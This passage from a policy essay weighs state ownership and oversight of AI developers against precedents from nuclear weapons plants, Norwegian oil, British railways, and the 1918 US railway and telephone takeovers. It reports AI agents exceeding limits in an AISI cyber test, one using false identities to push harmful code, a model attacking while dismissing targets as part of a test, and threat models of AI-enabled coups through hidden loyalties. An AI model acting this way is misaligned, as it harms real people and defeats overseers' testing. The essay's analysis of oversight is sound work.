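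In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The Commission held hearings on its cooling rules from January 1972, and researchers from its own laboratories testified that the evidence behind the rules was weak. The office that funded their safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, which had taken priority over that research. The Commission tightened the rules at the end of 1973, but by then it had lost much of its credibility.

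Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing civilian reactors, while weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept many of its predecessor's staff and some of their habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old wish to promote nuclear power still influenced how the NRC regulated it. The NRC later became tougher, and in 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

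### The weapons plants

The 1974 law did not give the NRC authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The government owned them, contractors ran them, and the Department of Energy wrote most of the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs from 1952 to 1989. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the soil for years. Local people learned how far the plutonium had spread only after the second fire, when independent scientists tested soil outside the fence.

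Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. In December 1949, as part of a military experiment, its operators deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, which drifted over nearby farms and towns. Residents found out in 1986, when campaigners and journalists got the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of records. The site still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked, and the cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

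Ordinary law was slow to reach these plants. The Department of Energy argued that its weapons plants were exempt from a 1976 hazardous waste law, but a federal court rejected the claim in 1984. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the department's Rocky Flats plant. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. It maintained that federal officials had known about its practices and accepted them.

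The government, as owner, was harder to punish than its contractor. Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy for pollution at a uranium plant, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such fines. Later that year, Congress gave up that immunity for hazardous waste violations.

It is hard to say how much of this damage came from the lack of an outside regulator. The plants also operated in secret and under military pressure, and most of Hanford's iodine releases date from the 1940s, when private factories also faced few environmental rules. The 1980s are a fairer test because private chemical companies by then had to obey the waste law that the Department of Energy said did not apply to Rocky Flats.

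The government also owned the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity company, but the Authority's reactors needed NRC licenses. In 1985, as the NRC and the Authority's own employees raised safety concerns, the Authority shut down all five of its working reactors. It could not restart them until the NRC was satisfied, which took three years for the first and 22 years for the last. In the same decade, Rocky Flats kept operating until the raid.

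The US Navy's reactors are the main exception. The Navy designs, runs and regulates them without NRC licenses, and in thousands of reactor-years it has had no reactor accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than three decades, interviewed its officers himself and expected them to report problems directly to him. Crews also live within a few meters of the reactor, which gives them a strong reason to care about its safety.

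The Navy program has a strong safety culture, with habits of reporting, heeding and correcting dangers even when this reduces output. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same power to police itself but lacked those habits. A government that relies on self-policing therefore depends on the people in charge, and on their successors, to maintain a safety culture.

### Norway's three bodies

Norway separated these roles almost from the start of its oil industry. In 1972 it set up Statoil, a national oil company, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, a technical regulator, while a ministry set policy. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* credits this arrangement with reducing conflicts of interest. Statoil could concentrate on business, and other agencies regulated every operator, including Statoil.

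In practice, Norway's system was less tidy than its design. Thurber and Istad describe in *Norway's Evolving Champion* how Statoil's first chief executive, the Labour politician Arve Johnsen, used his political influence to win special advantages in licensing. In 1985 Norway's parliament moved a large part of Statoil's oil income directly to the state, partly because the company had become so powerful. Johnsen left after huge cost overruns at a refinery, and Harald Norvik, who succeeded him in 1988, tried to put more distance between the company and politicians.

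The Directorate could stand up to Statoil partly because its civil servants had built up their own knowledge of oil and could compare Statoil with the foreign and other Norwegian companies working in the same waters. Thurber and Istad also stress that competition between socialist and conservative parties helped the country add new checks when a problem appeared.

Norway cared more about controlling its oil industry than about maximizing revenue, which makes it a closer match for the American debate about AI than most oil producers are.

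In 2001 the government sold a little under a fifth of Statoil and listed the shares in Oslo and New York. According to *Norway's evolving champion* (2011), a later version of the same study, Statoil's formal governance was by then beyond reproach. The New York listing also let American authorities pursue the company for corrupt payments it had made to win business in Iran, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $21 million. The state still owns two-thirds of the company, now called Equinor.

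#### The ten-country study

Development agencies have often recommended the Norwegian design to other oil producers. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries with very different arrangements and concluded that a successful oil industry doesn't require separating the three roles. Angola, for example, built a productive and fairly efficient industry with almost no formal separation.

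Separation worked in countries that had both capable institutions and strong political competition. Capable institutions matter because a regulator that knows less than the company has to rely on what the company says. Political competition matters because opposition parties have a reason to expose a failure that ministers would prefer to ignore.

| | Strong political competition | Unchallenged leaders |
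|---|---|---|
| **Capable institutions** | Separation works, as in Norway | One body can often do all three jobs, though a change of leadership may upset the arrangement |
| **Weak institutions** | The hardest case, such as Nigeria: no one can control the whole industry, and separation is hard to carry out | Better to combine the roles until officials gain experience |

The United States belongs in the top left of the table for most industries. Its position is less certain for AI, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Norway's approach would be to train and pay government experts before giving them a company to oversee.

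The study measured how well each country developed its oil, so it cannot show whether separation prevents accidents. Angola's success in producing oil is little evidence of how safely it did so. In Norway, 123 people died in 1980 when the Alexander L. Kielland capsized. The floating platform housed workers in a field run by an American company.

Accidents in other countries are more informative about the conflict of interest. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. The ministry that regulated offshore safety was also responsible for encouraging oil production. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991. In the United States, the agency that inspected offshore drilling also collected the government's income from it,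 until the government separated the two roles after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Private companies owned the rigs in both cases, so a government can have a stake in an enterprise's output without owning the enterprise.

### British railways under several owners

Britain's railways offer a more direct test of ownership, since the state sold them and then took them back within 30 years. The nationalized British Rail had safety problems in its last decade. In 1988 a loose wire caused a crash at Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. The technician responsible had had one day off in the previous 13 weeks.

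The inquiry recommended a system that automatically brakes any train about to pass a red signal. In 1995 the government decided that fitting it nationwide would cost too much for the lives it would save. After private companies took over the railway, trains passed red signals at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, and the crashes killed 38 people in all. A working system would have prevented both crashes, so responsibility for them spans public and private ownership.

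Andrew Evans, a transport safety specialist at Imperial College London, tested whether privatization had made the railways more dangerous. Safety had been improving for decades, so he first estimated that trend, in a form that can be written as

expected accidents in year *t* = K × e^(a + b·t)

Here K is the distance trains ran that year, a sets the starting level, and b is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when safety improves. Evans fitted the trend to data from 1967 to 1993 and extended it past privatization. Accidents afterward were no more frequent than the trend predicted, and less frequent by several measures.

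The numbers are too small to support a stronger claim. If the trend predicts six fatal train crashes over a period, chance alone would produce four or fewer about 29 percent of the time, even if nothing had changed. That would look like an improvement of at least a third. Newer trains and signals would probably have arrived under any owner. The evidence does not show whether private operation was safer or more dangerous.

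Averages can also hide a growing weakness. Railtrack, the private company that owned the tracks, had passed maintenance to contractors and lost much of its engineering knowledge. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack and its contractor had known about the cracks for months. Because Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same state, it imposed more than 1,200 emergency speed limits, which disrupted the whole network.

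Railtrack also had a conflict of interest, because until the end of 2000 it decided whether the safety plans of the train companies that paid to use its tracks were good enough. The Health and Safety Executive then took over the job. In October 2001, with Railtrack's repair and compensation bills mounting, the government put it into administration, a form of insolvency. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, replaced it in 2002 and soon brought track maintenance back in-house. Official statisticians have counted Network Rail as part of the public sector since 2014.

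The years after Hatfield were the safest in the railway's history. No passenger died in a train accident between February 2007 and August 2020, when a derailment in Scotland killed three people. For most of that time private companies ran the trains on tracks that were publicly owned or close to it, and the safety regulator and the accident investigation body were independent of the train companies and the track owner. Investigators traced the Scottish accident to a badly built drain, and a court fined Network Rail £6.7 million in 2023. Network Rail was prosecuted even though the state owned it, whereas state ownership had protected the American weapons plants from fines.

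Britain has been taking the remaining private passenger companies back into public ownership since May 2025, as their contracts end. The government plans for one public body, Great British Railways, to run most trains and tracks, with the safety regulator still outside it. It will take many years of accident figures to tell whether this affects safety.

### What outsiders can see of an AI developer's risks

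The dangers of an AI model are harder to inspect than physical faults in a reactor or cracks in a rail, because they include what the model might do in situations nobody has tested. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. The most capable model covered in Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, *Risk Report* (August 2026), was unreleased.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed parts of that assessment. Its October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it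 removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version could tell.

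METR had much deeper access for its next study, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could say less about what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

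METR used this access to disagree with Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's earlier review of the same section in Anthropic's February report concluded that the company did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

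These reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them, which is a weak basis for oversight. A government that owned the developer could strengthen oversight by giving reviewers a legal right to enter. It could also make oversight much worse, because Anthropic's reason for secrecy was commercial, while a state owner could classify the evidence and make publishing it a crime. Reviewers would also need security clearances from the government whose models they were judging. If the Department of Energy's weapons plants are any guide, the public might wait decades to learn of an accident.

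### A public body's own accident

Government AI experts also make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. To see the models' full capabilities, it left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

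AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Some affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the limits in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

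The behavior lasted from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. The team stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It had no system designed to monitor such tests as they ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to the agent to have no permitted solution.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It had some warning, since on 21 July it had reported cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. The mistake resembles Railtrack's, because both operators knew of a problem but had not worked out how far it extended.

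AISI responded quite differently from the weapons plants' owner. It published an account within about a week, described its own errors, told the people affected and asked METR for an independent review. AISI had less to lose than a developer because it had no product to sell. Outsiders had also seen some of the agents' activity, so it would have been difficult to hide. If a state-owned developer's model misbehaved on an internal network, no outsiders would see it.

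The separation between tester and developer also helped. AISI and Anthropic, which made the model, investigated the incident separately and published their results on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined all nine of the Mythos 5 runs that went wrong. AISI (2026) called the incident serious even without real-world harm, and said it had since improved the security and monitoring of its tests.

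Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

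They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. This would be hardest for a developer that judges its own models, because "it thought it was a test" is a convenient excuse for dismissing a result that would delay a release. A government that had promised a new model by a certain date would have the same incentive to accept that excuse.

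### What a checker would need

The outside bodies described above have very different powers.

| Checker | Access | Power to stop work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, for civilian reactors | By law | Yes | Most findings |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for US weapons plants | By law | No | Recommendations, unless classified |
| METR, at Anthropic | By agreement | No | Conclusions, with some evidence removed |
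| AISI, testing companies' models | By voluntary agreement | No | Its own reports |

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after problems at the weapons plants became a scandal. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each of the Board's recommendations, but the Board cannot fine anyone or close a plant. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that limited what the Board could see, and Congress strengthened the Board's legal right to access the following year.

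The Board is the most likely model for overseeing a state-owned AI developer, because it already handles secret work inside the government. Experience with the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors suggests that an agency with the NRC's power to stop work would be more effective. Congress could write that power into the law authorizing the purchase, when it would have the most influence over the terms.

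The checker would also need people who understand the models as well as the developer's researchers do. Few such people work for governments, and a state that had just bought a developer would be tempted to move them into the company, especially if many of its researchers had resigned. Norway had the advantage of building up its regulator and its oil company together, over years when neither had much to manage.

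## Limiting political use of the enterprise

A separate safety regulator such as Norway's can stop a dangerous operation, but it has no power over a minister who wants the enterprise to hire supporters or hold down prices before an election. Such political capture rarely begins with an obviously improper order. According to the R Street Institute, OECD reports describe state-owned enterprises as vulnerable to being used for patronage and political finance.

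| Channel | What those in office gain | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Loyal managers | Boards change soon after elections, and the new members know little about the industry |
| Prices | Grateful customers | Prices stay below cost while the Treasury covers the loss |
| Jobs | Grateful workers and towns | Staff numbers grow faster than output, or loss-making plants stay open |
| Contracts | Grateful suppliers | Few companies bid, and the same ones win at high prices |
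| Pressure on critics | Silence | Opponents lose services or permits that others in the same position keep |

Each of these signs can have a nonpolitical cause. A plant that loses money this year may be worth keeping if its owner expects demand to recover. Comparing the enterprise with a rival that has no political owner can help identify the cause, as can the timing of events. Venezuela's state oil company, for example, had three new boards in about three years before the government dismissed roughly half its staff.

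The United States government ran both the railways and the telephones during and after the First World War. Congress guaranteed the railways' income, and a government contract gave the main telephone company a similar guarantee. The two officials in charge had very different reputations, which makes the two cases a useful test.

### The railways, 1917 to 1920

By late 1917 American railways were failing to move war supplies. Loaded freight cars were being used as warehouses, and in some regions up to 85 percent of freight had priority status, which made the status meaningless. The law also forbade the companies to pool their traffic. According to *The Great Railroad War*, a book review in Railway Age, railway managers themselves asked the government to run the lines as one system.

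President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December 1917 and put William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary, in charge. McAdoo was also his son-in-law, as the National Constitution Center's *On This Day, Woodrow Wilson Seizes the Nation's Railroads* points out. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed each railway a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, whatever happened to its traffic. The government would keep any surplus and cover any loss.

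The guarantee protected shareholders from a government that might hold down rates to please customers. It also gave them less reason to object if McAdoo did so, because the Treasury would pay.

McAdoo filled the regional posts with experienced railway managers and told them to set aside loyalty to their old companies, according to Financial History (2024). The managers sent freight by shorter routes, shared cars and terminals, and combined ticket offices.

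He also set wages and rates. On 25 May 1918 he raised most freight rates by about 25 percent and passenger fares to at least three cents a mile, giving the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, one day's notice. The order covered journeys within states as well as between them, and appears in full in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919).

In *Railroads and Government*, the Princeton economist Dixon (1922) attributes the railroads' entire first-year deficit of about $200 million to a gap in timing. Wage increases applied from 1 January, but higher rates took effect only around the middle of the year. Each month of delay therefore cost the government roughly $33 million.

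The losses of 1919 are harder to excuse. Costs kept rising, but the Railroad Administration did not raise rates generally a second time. Dixon traces much of the deficit to this reluctance and to the government's labor policy, which included an eight-hour day with extra pay for overtime. Customers and workers gained at taxpayers' expense. The government did have a respectable reason to hold rates down, because higher freight charges would have raised prices across the economy.

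The estimated operating loss grew from about $900 million to more than $1.2 billion as officials worked through the claims. Dixon puts the total at at least $1.85 billion, including the six months after the railways were returned, when Congress guaranteed their income.

McAdoo's written rules on party politics were strict. On 31 August 1918, nine weeks before the congressional elections, he barred railway staff from raising money for parties, running campaigns or standing for most offices. Anyone who tried to coerce a colleague's vote would lose their job. He softened the order in October to match the rules for other federal employees. The rules do not prove how people behaved, and McAdoo himself was a leading contender for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1920.

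McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of control, partly to keep the railways out of the coming election campaign and partly to test unified operation in peacetime. The public was tired of wartime controls, and the proposal failed. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920, under a law that also strengthened federal regulation.

McAdoo's successor, Walker Hines, argued that federal control had cost less than private control would have. Dixon considered the first year a success and doubted that private managers would have done much better in the second, but he also thought five more years of guaranteed income would have ruined the companies' efficiency. Historians still disagree about what caused the 1917 crisis. Albro Martin blamed regulators who had refused the railways higher rates for years before the war. If he was right, political control of prices had already damaged the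 railways when the government took them over.

### The telephones under Burleson

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, used the Post Office, already a large public enterprise, for political ends. Adam Hochschild (Agence Global, 2020) reports that a Kansas senator got, in return for his vote on a tariff law, five postmasterships to hand out. Burleson also denied the *New York Call*, a socialist newspaper, the cheap newspaper postage rate for more than two years. The New Republic's *Burleson and The Call* (1920) objected that Congress had allowed him to hold back an unlawful issue, but not to shut out a newspaper permanently because of its views.

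Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephones since at least 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) gives the fullest account of how he got control of them. Congress had ignored a bill for permanent public operation, so his allies offered one that would expire with the war. President Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the measure on 16 July 1918 and used it six days later. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking over every telephone company.

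The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network, so Burleson left the companies' managers in place. In his contract with AT&T, which dominated the industry, he promised to maintain its $8-a-share dividend and cover its risks. He had expected AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to be an autocrat, but soon treated him as a confidential adviser. By early 1919 a board of industry executives was running the system.

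#### What AT&T gained

AT&T got several things it had wanted for years. In August 1918 Burleson let companies charge new customers $5 to $15 for installation, and after the armistice he cut the fee to $3.50 but made it permanent. He raised long-distance rates by 20 percent in January 1919 and approved higher local rates in March. Together the increases were worth about $50 million a year, and the Treasury still had to pay the companies about $13 million to cover the losses.

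Burleson also ordered competing companies to plan mergers wherever the public wanted them and the terms were fair, and he approved 34. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with Western Union's, he transferred control of the cables from its managers to Western Union. He later removed Commercial Cable's officers and directors as well.

This is capture by the industry as much as by politicians. An official who depends on a company's managers for advice will tend to see its problems as they do, and public authority then helps the company overcome obstacles that it could not alone. State regulators had been one such obstacle. Courts in ten states blocked some of the local rate increases, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the war power let Burleson set rates within a state.

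#### Labor and the return

Burleson disliked unions and thought strikes against the government were illegitimate, but telephone operators across much of New England walked out in April 1919. A telegraph workers' representative told Congress that his members had lost their extra pay for Sundays and, unlike railway workers, wanted their private employers back. Railway unions had far more political weight, which probably explains part of the difference.

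By the summer of 1919, customers, state regulators, unions and the companies all wanted the takeover to end. Representative James Aswell, who had sponsored it, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. Private control resumed at midnight on 31 July.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Burleson's fault. An AT&T vice president testified that the company's payroll had risen by more than half since 1915 and that the price of copper had doubled by 1917, so private owners would have sought higher rates too. Janson and Yoo hold Burleson largely responsible for AT&T's return to monopoly, while others blame the economics of telephone networks or weak enforcement of competition law. Thirty-four mergers is few for an industry that had about a thousand independent operators in Wisconsin alone. But in 1921 Congress made telephone mergers easier, much as Burleson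 had recommended, and AT&T's market share reached 80 percent by 1934. Burleson probably sped up a return to monopoly that was already under way.

The episode also put Americans off public ownership of telephones for the rest of the century. John and Laborie think the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project also helped discredit it.

### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted about $9 billion of federal support, mostly grants for chip factories, into a roughly 10 percent stake in Intel. Two weeks earlier the president had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his business ties to China, but dropped the demand after meeting him. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

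*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, a 2026 essay by the tax law professor Avi-Yonah, collects objections to the government's stake in Intel. Two former officials who had run the chip grants asked whether policymakers would now act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". Avi-Yonah finds some of the criticism exaggerated, because Taiwan's government has long supported Intel's main rival. That is a good argument for subsidizing Intel, but the officials who hold its shares for the government still have a conflict of interest, because they also decide on tariffs, grants and export licenses that affect its competitors.

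The golden share in U.S. Steel, which the government received when Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, gives it more direct power. The president can use it to block certain plant closures and moves of jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the commerce secretary reportedly said the president would use his veto. In December the company announced that it would restart a blast furnace there, citing customer demand. The plant may therefore be commercially viable, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials saved a viable plant or one that was only politically useful.

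A financial stake could distort safety decisions in AI too. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would be lenient on safety rules and then rescue the companies in a crisis. Senator Sanders's bill would strengthen that temptation by sharing the returns with voters. His fund would hold about $7 trillion in AI shares and pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. If all of that went to individuals, each American would get about $1,000. A safety rule that cut the value of the shares by a tenth would then cost each person about $100 a year, and voters would complain to their legislators.

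### The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and Anthropic

A government can also put heavy pressure on an AI developer without owning any of it. In early 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon, which was using Claude, for assurances that it would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. On 27 February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because compelling the company implies that the military cannot do without Claude, while the designation implies that using it is dangerous.

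Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

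The Pentagon had a serious argument, because Anthropic is not elected as the government is, and a supplier that can restrict a military tool may do so at a bad moment. But every developer that updates its own models can influence them in the same way, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any company that comes into conflict with an administration.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that these actions amount to licensing in practice, despite the June executive order.

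The government may have had good reasons, since the restriction on Fable 5 that followed Amazon's warning appears to be the same episode. Outsiders cannot check those reasons, however, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Customers could not tell whether a model had disappeared for 19 days because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the government.

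### Why capture of AI could be worse than patronage

Burleson needed postmasters, clerks and censors to carry out his wishes, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. Political abuse has always needed the cooperation of many people, which limits how far it can go.

Strong AI could remove much of that limit. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, watching the United States would take about 1.9 million people, and a government could not recruit that many secretly. If AI agents read people's messages, pick out critics and draft the cases against them, a few hundred trusted officials might be enough.

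Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research nonprofit Forethought. They describe three ways a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that no test detects and that the AI acts on later. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

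Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a less visible danger, that a government could influence what people read and write. If a model gave slightly worse help to the opposition's researchers, or slightly less detail about a minister's failures, that would be much harder to notice than a newspaper that stops arriving in the mail.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on assumptions that may be wrong. AI agents make mistakes, and large numbers of them can be hard to control. A government that took over one developer would still face others, including Chinese ones. The danger is much greater if one government body controls all the strongest models than if it owns one of several developers, so the number of independent developers matters more than who owns any one of them.

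### Private owners can abuse the same power

Supporters of public control can reply that a private owner could do all of this with less accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the founder of a private company. McAdoo banned party politics on the railways because, he wrote, private railway corporations had at times dominated whole states and coerced their employees' votes.

There are already small examples of political use in AI. In February 2025 users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Three months later it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. xAI blamed an employee for the first change and an unauthorized modification for the second. If xAI's account is right, someone inside the company could slant a widely used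 model without the company's approval, and outsiders found out only because the changes were clumsy.

Davidson and his co-authors include the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup. Amodei also named AI companies as a danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI.

A private AI company cannot jail its critics or tax its opponents' supporters, and the government can prosecute it. Public ownership would give control of the models to the government, which already has the power to punish. Whether that is better or worse than private ownership depends on whether elections, courts and the press can restrain a government more reliably than laws, rivals and customers can restrain a company. In an ordinary year in a stable democracy, the two kinds of restraint may work about equally well. The case for private ownership is stronger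 considering the worst government a country might elect in the next 20 years, because a takeover would be hard to reverse.

### Which safeguards have worked

Written time limits did more than promises in 1918. Wilson's assurance about strikes lasted six days, but because the two laws were temporary, McAdoo and Burleson had to win extensions, and both failed. The limits were still flawed because they depended on a peace treaty. Control of the telephones was to end when the country ratified one, and control of the railways no later than 21 months after that. The Senate then rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not formally end the war until 1921. If Congress had not acted sooner, federal control could have lasted until 1921 for the telephones and into 1923 for the railways. An emergency law for AI should therefore expire on a calendar date, since a race with China or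 a dangerous period in the technology has no clear end.

Fixed terms of office protect officials less reliably than they used to. Since *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of some agencies whom Congress had meant to protect from dismissal. A president might therefore be able to dismiss an AI developer's board of public trustees.

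Publishing orders helps because it lets people object to them. McAdoo and Burleson issued numbered orders with exact prices, and anger at Burleson's rates helped end his control. But a duty to publish can also lead officials to apply pressure privately. British ministers could legally give the nationalized industries general directions, which the industries had to publish in their annual reports, but they seldom did so and relied on informal persuasion instead. The U.S. Steel episode also became public through press reports of a private exchange. A law for a public AI developer would need to make unpublished instructions invalid, so that managers could safely ignore them, and protect staff who reported them.

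Courts have a mixed record. They stopped Truman's steel seizure within two months in 1952, but in 1919 the Supreme Court deferred to the war power, and in 2026 two courts reached opposite conclusions about related actions against Anthropic. Slowness is as much of a problem as deference. The appeals ruling came about seven months after the dispute began, when newer models had already replaced the ones at issue. Judges could do more if Congress set rules in advance for withdrawing a model, requiring a hearing within days and evidence, presented in secret if necessary.

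Competing suppliers are probably the strongest protection, although they do not always protect the company that resists. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the administration turned against Anthropic, which made Anthropic's refusal easier for the government to ignore. Competition also lets the public switch to a different model and lets researchers use rival models to detect political slant. Researchers could ask every model for help with the same set of letters criticizing politicians, changing only the politician's party. Suppose the public model refused 12 percent of the letters critical of the government and 4 percent of those critical of the opposition, while private models refused 5 percent of each. An auditor would then have good reason to look for an instruction or a training decision behind the gap. If Schneier and Sanders's public developer became the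 only one at the frontier, auditors would have no rival models of similar ability to compare with its own.

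## Choosing who owns and who operates

A government that owns an AI developer must also decide who runs it. It could pay a private organization to do so, as the United States does at Los Alamos. It could own a commercial company for some years and then sell it, as Britain did with the engine maker Rolls-Royce. It could also give the work to a ministry and its civil servants, as Britain once did with its telephones. These arrangements have different rules on hiring, pay, funding, competition and how the government exits, and those rules help determine whether the enterprise keeps the ability to do its work.

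### Laboratories run under contract

The United States began hiring contractors to run government laboratories during the Second World War. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the aim was to recruit the best scientists and complete the work. In 1943 the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university employed the staff.

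A physicist who moved to Los Alamos therefore joined a leading university rather than the civil service. Laboratory staff were legally university employees, and the Energy Department was responsible for the cost of their university pensions, according to the University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3.1* (2007). In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which competed with Los Alamos to design bombs even though the same university ran both.

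The terms of such a contract are easiest to see at Sandia, a branch of Los Alamos in Albuquerque that assembled weapons. By 1949 the university wanted to give it up because its regents thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime. The government's Atomic Energy Commission wanted AT&T to take over. The company had factories and a large research laboratory, and President Truman wrote to its president, Leroy Wilson, to ask. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988) describes the bargaining.

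Wilson insisted on taking no profit or fee. General James McCormack, who directed the Commission's military work, wanted to pay a fee so that the Commission could criticize the operation and make AT&T pay for blunders. AT&T's negotiator replied that a company working without a fee should be free to choose its methods. He rejected a draft that listed permitted costs in detail, and the final contract required only "good industrial practice".

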